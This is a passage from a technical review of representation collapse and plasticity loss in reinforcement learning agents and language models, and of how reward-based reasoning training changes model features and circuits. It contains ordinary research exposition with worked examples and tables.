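Many concepts started to become readable around step 32,000, while the network's choice of opening moves was also changing quickly. From step 64,000, a probe on the tenth block explained more than 75 percent of the variation in overall position scores from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine. The network's estimate of who was winning depended at first mostly on material, the pieces each side had left. King safety and mobility became important much later. The concepts developed in much the same way in a second training run. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) later extracted concepts from AlphaZero that were new to human chess and used puzzles to test whether four top grandmasters could learn them.

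McGrath and colleagues did not intervene on the activations, so their probes show only that the information is present. In the trained network, threats and material imbalance were easiest to read in the early blocks and much harder to read in later ones. The network had either used this information and discarded it, or re-encoded it in a form that a linear probe cannot read. This finding is useful for judging claims of collapse because research on collapse mostly examines the last hidden layer, often called the network's "features". The AlphaZero result suggests that this layer can lose distinctions even in a network that plays very well.

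### How bootstrapping narrows a representation

Many game-playing agents learn values, which are estimates of the total future reward after each possible action. In Q-learning, the network's estimate Q(s, a) for action a in state s moves towards a target:

target = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, the maximum is over the next actions a′, and γ is a discount slightly below one. The target contains the network's own estimate for the next state, which is called bootstrapping.

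Bootstrapping changes the targets during training even when the game stays the same. Suppose a corridor has three rooms, leaving the last one earns a reward of 1, γ is 0.9, and all estimates start at zero. The targets for the three rooms are 0, 0 and 1 in the first round of training, 0, 0.9 and 1 in the second, and 0.81, 0.9 and 1 in the third. The inputs change too, because an agent that learns to leave the first room starts to see the others.

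Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that effective rank falls steeply in networks trained this way. They trained agents on recorded play from Atari video games and counted the directions needed to account for 99 percent of the sum of the last hidden layer's singular values. By the end of training, the 512-dimensional layer used only 20 to 100 directions. More gradient steps on the same data made the rank fall further, and performance generally fell with it. Four times as much recorded play did not prevent the decline.

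Controlled tests in a simple grid world suggested that bootstrapping was the cause. The rank still fell when the researchers started every round of fitting with a new network, so damage accumulating in the weights cannot be the whole explanation. It also fell when the network only evaluated a fixed policy. But the collapse disappeared when they replaced the bootstrapped targets with the total rewards the agent actually collected.

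A simplified version of their theory suggests why. A network with a limited number of training steps fits some patterns in its targets well and others only partly. Let s be the fraction of a pattern that survives one round of fitting and discounting. Each round adds the reward again and passes on what survived from earlier rounds, so the pattern's strength builds up to

1 + s + s² + … = 1/(1 − s)

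If two patterns start out equally strong, repeated bootstrapping eventually brings one with s = 0.95 to a strength of 20 and one with s = 0.5 to only 2. As a few easy patterns come to dominate, the effective rank falls. Training on observed rewards doesn't feed the network's output back into its targets, so the gap doesn't compound.

### How a network loses the ability to learn

Earlier training can also leave a network's weights in a state that makes it slow to learn new targets, a problem called plasticity loss. In *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning*, Lyle, Rowland and Dabney (2022) measured this by training checkpoints from an agent's training run to imitate a randomly initialized network. After 50,000 steps of this training, later checkpoints had modestly higher error in most Atari games. In a simpler test, they trained networks on 30 successive sets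 of random targets for the same 1,000 images. Small networks became steadily worse at fitting new targets, but networks with about a million parameters became better.

Rank declined consistently only in games with rare rewards. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent can play for a long time without earning a reward, so a network that outputs zero for every screen has almost no error. Training then does little to make the network represent different screens differently. In some agents, all the activations of the last hidden layer shrank towards zero. Among agents that had not reached human level, those with a low rank scored less than half the human average, while those with a high rank tended to score more. One run on a version of Pong with rarer rewards started to learn only after its representation had recovered from a collapse. Lyle and colleagues conclude that a high enough rank is necessary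 for progress but does not guarantee it.

In the usual account of collapse, these problems form a chain that begins with the changing inputs and targets. Each hidden unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, called its pre-activation. Many networks then apply a ReLU function, which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. Pre-activations often grow as training continues. *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Klein, Luther and colleagues (2024), describes one likely reason in value learning: as the agent improves, its value targets rise, large errors produce large gradients, and the weights grow. Exploration may also contribute in continuous control, where an agent sets quantities such as joint forces. *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes agents whose actions become too uniform too early.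 Because the policy gradient varies inversely with the spread of the actions, halving the spread roughly doubles the size of the updates.

Large updates can push a unit's pre-activation below zero for every input, so that the unit always outputs zero. Because ReLU is flat below zero, no gradient reaches the incoming weights of such a "dead" unit, and it can revive only if changes in earlier layers alter its inputs. Each dead unit also lowers the layer's maximum possible rank by one, so if 505 of 512 units are dead, the rank can be at most 7. If all 512 are dead, no gradient passes through the layer, and the reward signal no longer updates the weights below it.

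### Collapse in PPO

The early work on collapse concerned value learning. In *No Representation, No Trust*, Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024) asked whether representations also collapse in PPO, which does not train its policy on bootstrapped targets and whose clipping should prevent sudden changes.

The researchers trained agents for 100 million frames on each of six Atari games. They also trained agents to control simulated bodies in four MuJoCo tasks (Ant, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Humanoid), using two activation functions. The policy and the value estimate had separate networks, without normalization layers. The researchers varied the number of epochs, which are passes over each batch of experience before the agent collects a new one. Adding epochs trains the network more on old data, but doesn't change the policy that clipping should allow it to reach. They ran each setting with five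 random seeds.

The pre-activations of the policy network grew in every environment. The network's rank eventually declined in five of the six Atari games and in seven of the eight combinations of MuJoCo task and activation function. Performance collapsed in three of the six games and three of the four MuJoCo tasks. More epochs made the collapse happen sooner, but with long enough training it happened at every epoch setting. The network also became worse at fitting new targets, most sharply around the time its rank collapsed. In Phoenix, a space-shooting game, the rank of the value network was still high when the policy failed, so bad value estimates were not the cause. In Gravitar, where rewards are rare, the value network collapsed first.

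A collapsed policy is easy to mistake for one that is exploring. Entropy was high here, so the collapse would not show up in the usual check, which looks for falling entropy as a sign that an agent has settled on a few actions too early. With every unit in the last hidden layer dead, the action scores come only from the output layer's constant biases. If four actions have biases of 0.1, 0, 0 and −0.1, their probabilities are all between 22 and 28 percent, whatever is on the screen. Average entropy cannot distinguish this policy from one that has good reason to be uncertain in each state. Moalla and colleagues identified the failure by measuring how much the action probabilities varied between states and finding no variation.

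Clipping fails because PPO applies it separately to each sampled state and action, but an update for one state also changes the policy in any state with a similar representation. Once all representations lie along the same line, every update changes the policy in every state, and clipping doesn't account for the changes in the other states.

A small example shows the problem, with two actions and a last hidden layer in which only one unit is still active. The unit's activation is 1 in state x and 3 in state y, and d is the difference between the two actions' output weights. The first action then has probability σ(d) in x and σ(3d) in y. At the start d is 0, so both probabilities are 50 percent. The first action did well in both states, and the clip limit is 20 percent, so neither probability should rise above 60 percent. The probability in y reaches 60 percent when d is about 0.14, and samples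 from y stop contributing. But samples from x continue to increase d until it is about 0.41, when the probability in x also reaches 60 percent. By then the probability in y is 77 percent, which is 54 percent above its starting value.

The Atari runs fit this explanation, at least near collapse. In Phoenix, violations of the clip limit had no clear relation to rank while rank was high, but became much larger once rank fell to single digits. Moalla and colleagues argue that the two problems reinforce each other, because a poor representation weakens clipping and the larger updates damage the representation further. They do not claim that this loop explains the slow decline that comes first, and they say the causes of that decline need more study.

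### Remedies and their causal support

Moalla and colleagues tested the account by restraining the pre-activations directly. Their method, Proximal Feature Optimization (PFO), adds a penalty to the PPO loss:

penalty = average over states s of ‖φ(s) − φ_old(s)‖²

Here φ(s) is the vector of pre-activations in the last hidden layer, and φ_old(s) is the same vector at the time the agent collected the batch. Clipping limits changes in the action probabilities, and PFO adds a limit on changes in the representation. With PFO, pre-activations grew less, fewer units died, rank was higher and clip violations were smaller. Performance no longer collapsed in Phoenix or NameThisGame, the two Atari games examined most closely. This is good evidence that uncontrolled changes in the representation contribute to the failure. It does not show that loss of rank in particular is responsible, because the penalty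 also slows other changes in the network.

They also let the policy and the value estimate share all layers except their outputs. Sharing protected the policy in Phoenix and NameThisGame but made it collapse in Gravitar. Rare rewards seemed a likely reason, so the researchers hid 90 percent of the rewards in Phoenix at random, and sharing became harmful there too. Since the game was the same, this is strong evidence that scarce rewards made the difference. Changing how the optimizer accumulates past gradients improved rank in the Atari games but did not prevent collapse.

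A cruder remedy is to reset the weights. A hard reset replaces some or all of them with new random weights, and a soft reset blends the old weights with new random ones. Hard resets suit agents that store past experience, because the network can quickly relearn from it. Resets reliably improve performance on many benchmarks, but Klein and colleagues note that nobody knows whether they work by reviving dead units, shrinking the weights, improving optimization or some combination. Resets may also improve exploration.

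A method called plasticity injection gives a cleaner test of whether lost plasticity is holding an agent back. It freezes the output part of the network, h, and adds two identical copies of a fresh one:

Q(s) = h(s) + h₁(s) − h₂(s)

Only h₁ trains from then on. The two copies cancel at first, so the change doesn't immediately alter the agent's behaviour, but it gives the agent fresh weights to learn with. If performance then improves substantially, the old weights must have been limiting what the agent could learn.

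Normalization is among the most effective remedies. LayerNorm shifts and rescales a layer's pre-activations for each input so that they average zero. Some of them must then be positive, so the whole layer cannot die unless learned offsets push them all below zero. Klein and colleagues list other possible reasons that LayerNorm helps, including an indirect effect on the learning rate, and conclude that researchers can't yet say which matters most.

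Auxiliary losses can shape a network's representations when the reward provides no training signal. Initial Feature Regularization (InFeR), proposed by Lyle and colleagues, adds extra outputs to the network and trains them to keep the values they had before training began. The last hidden layer must therefore preserve enough information to compute them. InFeR substantially improved scores in Montezuma's Revenge without any new exploration method, which suggests that poor representations, as well as poor exploration, had held the agents back. But auxiliary tasks can also interfere with learning from the reward. In the researchers' experiments, training agents to predict random quantities raised the rank of their representations but could impair learning in complex games with frequent rewards.

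Some remedies treat one symptom and worsen another. *AltNet* (2025) notes that penalties on large weights can slow their growth but sometimes aggravate rank collapse, because they pull all weights towards zero. Other results count against simple explanations, such as the theory that plasticity declines because a sharply curved loss makes training unstable. Klein and colleagues' survey describes an experiment in which an optimizer designed to find flatter regions reduced the curvature, but resets produced better performance while leaving the curvature much higher. The survey concludes that the field has found many correlations but has rarely established causation. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) similarly notes that methods that reset individual units work in practice but don't explain why plasticity declines.

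### When collapse is survivable

Recent work suggests that dead units and falling rank are less reliable warnings than previously thought. Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not*, ran 612 training runs on MuJoCo tasks, mostly with Soft Actor-Critic, an algorithm that learns from stored experience. To provoke failures, they used very wide value networks without normalization and up to 16 gradient updates per move. In HalfCheetah, more than three-quarters of the units in the last hidden layer became dormant, or nearly inactive relative to the rest of the layer, but the agents kept improving and none of the runs diverged.

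In Walker2d and Ant, some runs diverged and others with identical settings did not, so the researchers could test which early signs predicted failure. They measured each sign after 15,000 moves and scored how well it separated the runs that would diverge within 80,000 moves from those that would not. A score of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is chance.

| Early sign | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|
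| Share of dormant units | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| Fall in rank after learning starts | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| Growth of value estimates | 0.78 | 0.98 |

The fall in rank was a useful warning of divergence, unlike the number of dormant units. But rank tended to start falling at about the same time as the value estimates started growing, so its fall may be another symptom of the same process. None of the 32 Walker2d runs with LayerNorm diverged, compared with 17 of the 32 without it, but LayerNorm lowered the typical return.

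These results are compatible with the PPO collapses. The layers were 2,048 units wide, so a network with three-quarters of its units dormant could still have about 500 active ones, whereas the collapsed PPO policies had none. Dormancy may still have hurt the HalfCheetah agents, which earned higher returns with periodic resets in all six matched comparisons, though the resets may have helped for other reasons.

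The share of dormant units also needs to be compared with the share in an untrained network. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) compares gradient-based agents with agents that improve through random mutation as their tasks change. Dormancy rose during gradient-based training but stayed flat under mutation, at about the level of an untrained network on the same states. A researcher who measured dormancy only at the end of training could therefore blame training for units that were inactive from the start. Resetting dormant units kept the rise in dormancy near zero in PPO.

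### Do language models lose plasticity?

The PPO study used small networks without normalization or weight decay, so its results may not carry over to language models. Modern language models normalize activations throughout and have residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output. If most of the units in one layer become inactive, information can still bypass them, which isn't possible when the last layer of an Atari agent dies.

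Language models can lose plasticity even without reward training. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained models with 5 million to 314 million non-embedding parameters. The models predicted text in eight languages, one after another, for 5 billion tokens each, and then repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After each cycle, the researchers trained a temporary copy of the model on Vietnamese, which was not in the cycle, and measured how quickly its prediction loss fell.

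At first, training on other languages helped most models learn Vietnamese. Eventually every model became slower to learn it. The decline began after the first cycle in the two smallest models and after the seventh in a model with 83 million parameters. The researchers fitted a power law to these onset points:

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ · P^0.83

T is the number of 5-billion-token blocks before the decline begins, and P is the number of parameters. Doubling a model's size therefore multiplies the number of training tokens before the decline by about 1.8. With the unrounded exponent, the formula predicts that the decline begins after 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with 1 billion parameters and after about 9 trillion tokens for a model with 7 billion parameters. Both predictions extrapolate well beyond the model sizes tested, though they are consistent with earlier evidence that very long pretraining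 makes billion-parameter models harder to fine-tune.

The decline also appeared when three of the smaller models trained on all eight languages mixed together, so it does not require abrupt changes of task. Its cause is as unclear as in game-playing agents. In the 53-million-parameter model, over 95 percent of the units in one layer became dormant. But in the 12-million-parameter model, which lost the most plasticity, dormancy stopped rising after the fifth cycle while learning continued to get worse. Neither the size of the weights nor changes in attention tracked the decline consistently. The effect was also small enough that differences between the training languages could obscure it, making it much milder than the collapse in an agent that can no longer perceive its screen.

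This study provides little evidence about reward training itself. A typical reinforcement learning run makes far smaller updates than pretraining. RLVR can lower effective rank, but the decline is milder than in the collapsed game agents. Long runs still sometimes fail. In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), extending one run caused a sudden drop in scores on programming problems, and other runs stopped improving while their KL divergence from the reference model jumped. The researchers replaced the reference model and cleared the optimizer's memory of past gradients, and training could then progress again. Neither step reinitializes the network's weights, so the model had evidently not lost its ability to learn, and the KL penalty or the optimizer was a more likely obstacle.

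Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, report a more serious failure in GRPO-style training. Late in long runs on mathematics problems, performance collapsed under every standard method they compared. When prompted to solve a problem in different ways, the models could no longer use many of the strategies. This result does not establish whether the hidden layers had lost the information behind those strategies. Their remedy, Mesh Learning, exposes the model to several strategies and stops any one from dominating. It prevented the collapse in two model families. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) attributes a related narrowing to interference, in which learning to solve some problems makes others harder. On-policy sampling adds to this by reinforcing solutions to problems that the model could solve early on.

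This kind of interference resembles the failure of clipping in PPO. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) finds that a model's representations of different contexts often point in similar directions, so an update for one context also affects others and tends to make the model more confident in the answers it samples. But similar directions alone are not evidence of collapse, because a few very large activations can make most of a language model's representations look alike. *ECHO* (2026) describes a stronger parallel in preference training, where models learned to rank answers almost perfectly while their own writing degenerated into one repeated token.

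*When RL Fails after SFT* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct claim that models can lose plasticity before reward training. Language models given too much supervised fine-tuning often improved little under later reinforcement learning. These models gave overconfident predictions and had sharply curved losses, as some game-playing agents do after losing plasticity. A method called Rejuvenation restored much of the benefit of reinforcement learning.

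An overconfident model could also fail to improve because it gives nearly the same answer every time, which produces few GRPO groups with mixed rewards. This could happen even if its weights were still able to learn. We could distinguish the two explanations with the test that Lyle and colleagues used on Atari agents, by training each checkpoint on the same new set of written answers for the same number of steps and comparing the remaining errors. A checkpoint should learn these answers more slowly too if it has lost plasticity, but not if it only lacked varied samples.

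## Which features reasoning training strengthens and weakens

Reasoning training with RLVR usually keeps most of a language model's features but makes some more active and others less. Researchers have traced these changes mainly in models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters trained on mathematics, and they disagree about how large the changes are. Some describe small changes to a few features near the output, while others report that reinforcement learning restructures how a model processes a problem.

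### A late change, mostly in formatting

Du and colleagues followed Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct through 600 steps of GRPO on mathematics problems, saving 13 checkpoints, one at the start and one every 50 steps after that. The reward was 1 only if the answer was correct and appeared inside a required wrapper, such as a pair of answer tags. They used the fixed dictionary of Fixed-SAE Track, which has 12,288 features, 32 of them active at a time. They measured drift at the last token of the prompt, just before the model begins to write.

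The features changed smoothly during training, and only about ten changed substantially. The largest drift of any feature was 0.013 at layers 6 and 13, 0.017 at layer 20, 0.032 at layer 24 and 0.060 at layer 27 of 28. Only the trend across layers is informative, because these figures have no natural unit and the paper elsewhere lists drifts of up to 0.81 for leading features. However, drift could grow with depth even if training altered every layer equally, because each layer adds its output to what it receives, so later layers inherit the changes made in earlier ones.

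To interpret the features, the researchers examined the generated tokens that activated each one most. The features that strengthened responded to arithmetic operators, the edges of LaTeX formulas, paragraph breaks and the start of new reasoning steps. Those that weakened responded to the problem's entities and units, and to the connecting text between steps. Selecting features by their correlation with the reward gave a similar list, including one for paragraph breaks with a correlation of 0.93.

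Content features probably fell because the model was preparing to start a first step and was less likely to restate the question. Later tokens can still retrieve the problem's details through attention to the prompt. Some of the weakened features, in a base model specialized for mathematics, were worth losing because they responded to malformed characters, stray text in other scripts, leaked code and runs of blank lines.

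Du and colleagues repeated the analysis with other reinforcement learning algorithms. Across all features, drift had an average correlation of 0.42 between runs. The features that GRPO and REINFORCE suppressed most had a higher overlap (0.61) than the features they amplified most (0.28). Formatting features also strengthened in models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, but experiments on what those features cause were inconclusive at these sizes.

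The change was small but not negligible. By the last checkpoint, the overlap between the active features and those of the base model had fallen from 1 to 0.716. The dictionary did not account for about 52 percent of the variance in that layer's activations, so this method could have missed changes in that portion of the layer's activity.

### How much of the gain is format

Du and colleagues graded every answer for strict accuracy, which, like the reward, requires a correct answer inside the wrapper, and for lenient accuracy, which accepts a correct answer in any format. They also recorded how often the model produced a valid wrapper. They then steered the base model by adding the directions of the amplified features to its activations at layer 27.

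| Condition | Strict accuracy | Lenient accuracy | Wrapper present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.050 | 0.275 | 0.092 |
| Steering, strength 5 | 0.075 | 0.250 | 0.317 |
| Steering, strength 10 | 0.192 | 0.333 | 0.600 |
| Steering, strength 15 | 0.117 | 0.200 | 0.467 |
| Steering, strength 20 | 0.000 | 0.008 | 0.033 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.175 | 0.308 | 0.533 |

Strict accuracy is roughly lenient accuracy multiplied by the wrapper rate, so the gain can be split between the two. The product is 0.275 × 0.092, or 0.025, for the base model and 0.308 × 0.533, or 0.164, after reinforcement learning. If only the wrapper rate had changed, the product would have reached 0.147, so better formatting alone accounts for about 87 percent of the increase. In one school-level word problem, the base model correctly reached 7 but left out the wrapper, while the trained model did essentially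 the same arithmetic and included the wrapper.

Steering at strength 10 matched reinforcement learning. The confidence intervals imply a test of 120 problems, so scores of 0.192 and 0.175 differ by only two problems. The paper's abstract reports about 80 percent recovery, but the figures in its table show a full match. The match is good evidence that amplifying these features is enough to produce the change in format, but weak evidence about reasoning, because lenient accuracy hardly changed with either steering or reinforcement learning.

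Worked examples in the prompt, which show the model what an answer should look like, can have a similar effect. In a separate evaluation, they raised the base model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, from 39.6 to 74.8 percent, close to the 76.0 percent that the trained model reached without examples. On MATH-500, which has harder problems, examples raised accuracy only from 36.0 to 45.2 percent, while reinforcement learning raised it to 61.4 percent. Examples therefore improved accuracy almost as much as training did on GSM8K, but only about a third as much on MATH-500.

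Answer format also explains little of the gain on some other tasks. Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, trained three small models with GRPO to play Tic-Tac-Toe. When they forced the untrained models to use the required answer template, the models found the best move 0.4 to 8.0 percent of the time, compared with 27 to 76 percent for the trained models.

### Longer training and the arithmetic features

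The 600-step run had levelled off because its learning rate was shrinking on a schedule. When Du and colleagues restarted from that plateau and trained for another 2,000 steps at a constant rate, lenient accuracy rose from 0.300 to 0.408, strict accuracy from 0.050 to 0.408, and the wrapper rate from 0.108 to 0.983. Lenient accuracy ignores format, so its rise suggests better reasoning. But the figures again appear to come from a test of 120 problems, on which the gain would be 13 problems, so the result needs repeating on a larger test.

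About 86 percent of the total feature amplification occurred in the first 50 steps, mostly in formatting features, while features associated with reasoning changed later. A short run is therefore a poor guide to the effects of a long one. Gains also depended on the starting model. Versions already tuned for mathematics gained little in lenient accuracy, while the mathematics base model gained 10 to 15 points. Even in that case, repeated sampling from the base model could solve the problems that training appeared to have made solvable.

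To find the features that do arithmetic, the researchers looked for ones that were strong in the base model's rare correct answers, responded more to hard mathematics than to trivial questions, increased with training on several tests, and dominated the later part of an answer. Removing these features from the trained model lowered lenient accuracy from 0.358 to 0.242 on GSM8K and from 0.208 to 0.117 on MATH-500. Removing a set of formatting features changed accuracy by less than 0.01, and removing random sets of the same size had almost no effect. Without the arithmetic features, the model still wrote orderly steps but got the numbers wrong. Its scores on general knowledge and logical deduction barely changed, so these features are for arithmetic rather than for reasoning in general.

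Adding these features to the base model raised accuracy by at most 0.06, when they were held at a fixed level, compared with about 0.34 from reinforcement learning. Their activity faded during an answer in the base model but persisted in the trained one. Holding features at a fixed level may suit formatting, where the same few tokens are useful in almost every answer. Arithmetic needs different quantities at different steps, and strengthening a feature does not supply them.

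The base model may partly lack the ability to use its reasoning mechanisms at the right time. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) built hybrids by steering a base model towards particular kinds of reasoning step as it answered. Across nine pairs of base and reasoning models, the hybrids closed about 76 percent of the performance gap when the reasoning model was trained by reinforcement learning, but only 11 percent when it was trained by SFT on another model's reasoning. They conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use mechanisms it already has. This agrees with the symbol-arithmetic experiments of Krishnamurthy and colleagues, in which training mostly taught the model to match each problem to a known strategy.

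Other learned behaviours may depend on far fewer features. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026) traces tool use to one feature, using a crosscoder that reserves part of its dictionary for each of the models it compares. This design tends to concentrate differences between the models in the reserved features, which could make a learned behaviour appear to depend on fewer features than it does.

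### The same problems with and without a teacher

Du and colleagues had no supervised run for comparison. Shi and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B on 47,000 mathematics problems, once with GRPO and once with SFT, and later repeated the comparison on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Both methods improved mathematics, but their effects elsewhere differed sharply. These are the percentages for Qwen2.5-7B:

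| Test | Before training | After SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 40.0 | 69.2 | 71.4 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 77.6 | 30.1 | 76.1 |
| SciQ (elementary science) | 86.9 | 79.4 | 90.7 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 41.9 | 37.0 | 42.5 |

The supervised model probably lost less knowledge than its fall on CommonsenseQA suggests. The test's questions have five options, so guessing scores 20 percent. Qwen3-4B-Base scored 20.1 percent before reinforcement learning on mathematics and 50.5 percent after. That training is unlikely to have taught it much about everyday life, so the test must also measure how readily a model applies what it knows to this type of question. SFT may have damaged that ability in Qwen2.5-7B.

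Both methods used the same problems, but the supervised models copied full solutions by a larger model, Qwen3-32B, while the reinforcement learning models wrote their own. The learning rate for supervised training was also fifty times higher. The comparison therefore cannot isolate the effect of a reward.

Shi and colleagues trained crosscoders on each model's middle layer to compare features. After both SFT and reinforcement learning, most features had a relative norm near 0.5, meaning the base and trained models shared them. After SFT, many features scored above 0.8, and some of the base model's features had almost no counterpart in the trained model. After reinforcement learning, few features were close to either extreme.

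A crosscoder trained on the base, supervised and reinforcement learning models together showed the same contrast. A feature's score for each model is that model's share of the feature's total direction length, so a fully shared feature scores one third for each. Many more features belonged mainly to the supervised model than to the reinforcement learning model. The standard crosscoder loss may inflate both counts, so the contrast is more reliable than the counts. The choice of text could still favour the supervised model, because half of the crosscoders' training text was long reasoning by DeepSeek-R1, which resembles what the supervised model had learned to write.

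A feature that looks specific to a trained model may also build on one the model had before training. Ward, Lin and colleagues studied backtracking, in which a model abandons a line of reasoning and tries another, in a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers. They found a direction in the original Llama model that caused backtracking when added to the trained model's activations. Supervised training had at least partly repurposed an existing direction.

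Shi and colleagues also compared the fifty most model-specific features at five points during training. The list settled early during SFT, but during reinforcement learning, neighbouring checkpoints shared almost none of these features until near the end. They interpret this as a gradual search for useful features. Random variation could also explain it, because when nearly every feature scores close to 0.5, small differences decide which fifty rank highest. Each checkpoint also had its own crosscoder, so the lists may not be comparable. Du and colleagues, who used one fixed dictionary, found that most of the amplification happened early.

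### Switching the shared features on and off

To explain why training on mathematics helped on other kinds of tests, Shi and colleagues collected the questions the base model got wrong and the reinforcement learning model got right. For each of five tests outside mathematics, they found the features that were more active in the reinforcement learning model at the last token of these questions. They kept only the features that appeared for all five tests, which left 50 in the 4-billion-parameter model and 16 in the 7-billion-parameter one.

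They then set these features to zero in the trained model, and to a fixed high value in the base model. They had chosen questions that the trained model answers correctly and the base model answers incorrectly, so any disturbance can only lower the trained model's score or raise the base model's. Guessing at random would raise the base model's score by 25 points on a test with four options. The table compares the reported changes, in percentage points, with this guessing rate. The researchers did not use LogiQA or PIQA to choose the features.

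| Test | Gain from guessing | 4B: features zeroed | 4B: features amplified | 7B: features zeroed | 7B: features amplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 25 | −46.2 | +36.3 | −21.9 | +12.5 |
| CommonsenseQA | 20 | −43.9 | +36.0 | −24.4 | +24.4 |
| SciQ | 25 | −14.0 | +38.0 | −44.4 | +55.6 |
| LogiQA | 25 | −24.5 | +23.3 | −24.0 | +24.0 |
| PIQA | 50 | −17.6 | +28.2 | −11.8 | +32.9 |

The gain of 55.6 points on SciQ is far more than guessing would give, so on that test the features seem to help the base model use knowledge it already had. On the two new tests, no gain exceeds the guessing rate. Shi and colleagues take these results as evidence of a general mechanism for transfer, but they do not report results for the same intervention with random features or on questions the base model had answered correctly. Without those controls, the evidence for a mechanism that carries over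 to new tasks is much weaker than the evidence that these features matter on some of the original tests.

### Stronger and more varied connections

Features describe what the activations at one layer contain. Circuit analysis examines how the parts of a network affect one another. In a transformer, each attention or feed-forward block adds its output to a running total that all later blocks read, so there is a connection, or edge, from each block to every later one. Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry*, estimated the importance of each edge by approximating how much the model's loss would change without it:

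importance ≈ −∇L(H) · O

Here O is the earlier block's output, H is the later block's total input, and ∇L(H) is the gradient of the loss with respect to H. One forward and one backward pass are enough to score every edge. The loss is higher when the model assigns a lower probability to the opening part of its own answer.

They compared four pairs of public models with about 7 billion parameters, before and after reward or preference training, on problems that both models in a pair solved in answers of similar length. One measure was the average size of the edge scores. Another was kurtosis, which is high when a few edges have extreme scores. For competition problems from the MATH dataset, using the longest stretch of answer available for each pair, the changes were:

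| Model pair | Training | Average edge score | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math | GRPO | +7% | −38% |
| Mistral | PPO | +13% | −23% |
| Distilled Qwen | GRPO | +24% | −28% |
| Qwen2.5 | DPO | −4% | −10% |

After PPO and GRPO, more connections contributed to the answer and the model depended less on a few dominant ones, with some exceptions when the researchers used only the first few tokens of each answer. The connection scores also became more varied in most settings. DPO did not consistently increase strength or variety, though kurtosis fell.

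Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to on-policy sampling, which exposes a model to many of its own solutions and might strengthen pathways it seldom used before. That is plausible, but they had only one DPO pair, which came from a different model family and training project. Its preference data was also refreshed periodically during training, so the model did not learn from one fixed set of answers.

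In a further experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct at two sampling temperatures, where a higher temperature makes sampling more random. Accuracy on GSM8K reached 51.2 percent at a temperature of 0.6 but stalled at about 36.5 percent at 1.0, and the internal measures rose less at the higher temperature. The researchers treat this as evidence that the circuit changes cause the improvement. But temperature also changes the samples the model learns from, so poorer samples could have caused both the weaker circuits and the lower accuracy. Testing causation would require blocking the strengthened edges while keeping the sampling the same.

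### The case for restructuring

Rahman, Gurugubelli and colleagues (2026) use the strongest wording in *Probing the Origins of Reasoning Performance*, concluding that reinforcement learning "fundamentally restructures" how models represent and process reasoning problems. They trained linear probes on each layer to predict whether a model's answer was correct. The probes tended to be more accurate on models trained by reinforcement learning than on supervised ones. The researchers also replaced each layer's activity with its average, one layer at a time. In the reinforcement learning models, the layers' importance to performance increased with depth, while in the supervised models it was spread evenly across layers.

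The probe result is an example of feature sharpening, since correct and incorrect answers became easier to separate. However, the code that Rahman and colleagues released takes activations from each model's own answers to synthetic mathematics questions. A model that makes fewer careless errors, or whose wrong answers are more obviously wrong, would be easier to probe even if its representation of correctness had not improved.

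The layer result is more about which layers the model uses than what they represent. A small change in a few late features could make late layers much more important, so the result is compatible with the drift that Du and colleagues found. The released code runs this experiment on DeepSeek-Math models, where the reinforcement learning version was trained from the supervised version. A difference in layer importance between the two would show what reinforcement learning changes after supervised fine-tuning, not what it would do in place of supervised fine-tuning.

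### Weighing a small edit against a restructuring

Model size does not explain the disagreement. The evidence for a small edit comes from models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and the claims of reorganization come from models of similar size. Size may still have some effect, since Shi and colleagues found more model-specific features at 7 billion parameters than at 4 billion. None of these studies covers the much larger models that leading companies train.

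Longer training allows more change. Du and colleagues found that reasoning improved after most of the formatting change was complete. Chan and colleagues, who detected local rearrangement with a neighbourhood measure, found that the coordinates of the representation space shifted only in prolonged runs. A result from a few hundred steps therefore may not hold for a run of several thousand. Differences in training length may also help explain why two studies of the same starting model disagree.

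Du and colleagues and Nagar and Tan both studied Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct at the last prompt token. Du and colleagues found the largest changes in late layers, whereas Nagar and Tan found them around layer 12, with late layers comparatively stable. Nagar and Tan trained the model on a game for up to 2,240 steps, while Du and colleagues trained it on mathematics for 600, and either difference could have contributed to the different results. The choice of measure may also have contributed. Nagar and Tan labelled Tic-Tac-Toe positions by properties such as whose turn it was and how far the game had progressed, then measured how well each property separated the positions along the main axis of a two-dimensional map of the activations.

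On that measure, the separation by turn at layer 12 fell from 5,285 to 316, while the separation by stage of the game rose from 274 to 2,330. These large changes do not by themselves show a major reorganization of the network, because the maps came from t-SNE, a method for drawing high-dimensional data. It is designed to keep similar points together but does not reliably preserve larger distances. Its axes also have no fixed meaning, so a property can become less visible along one axis without becoming weaker in the network.

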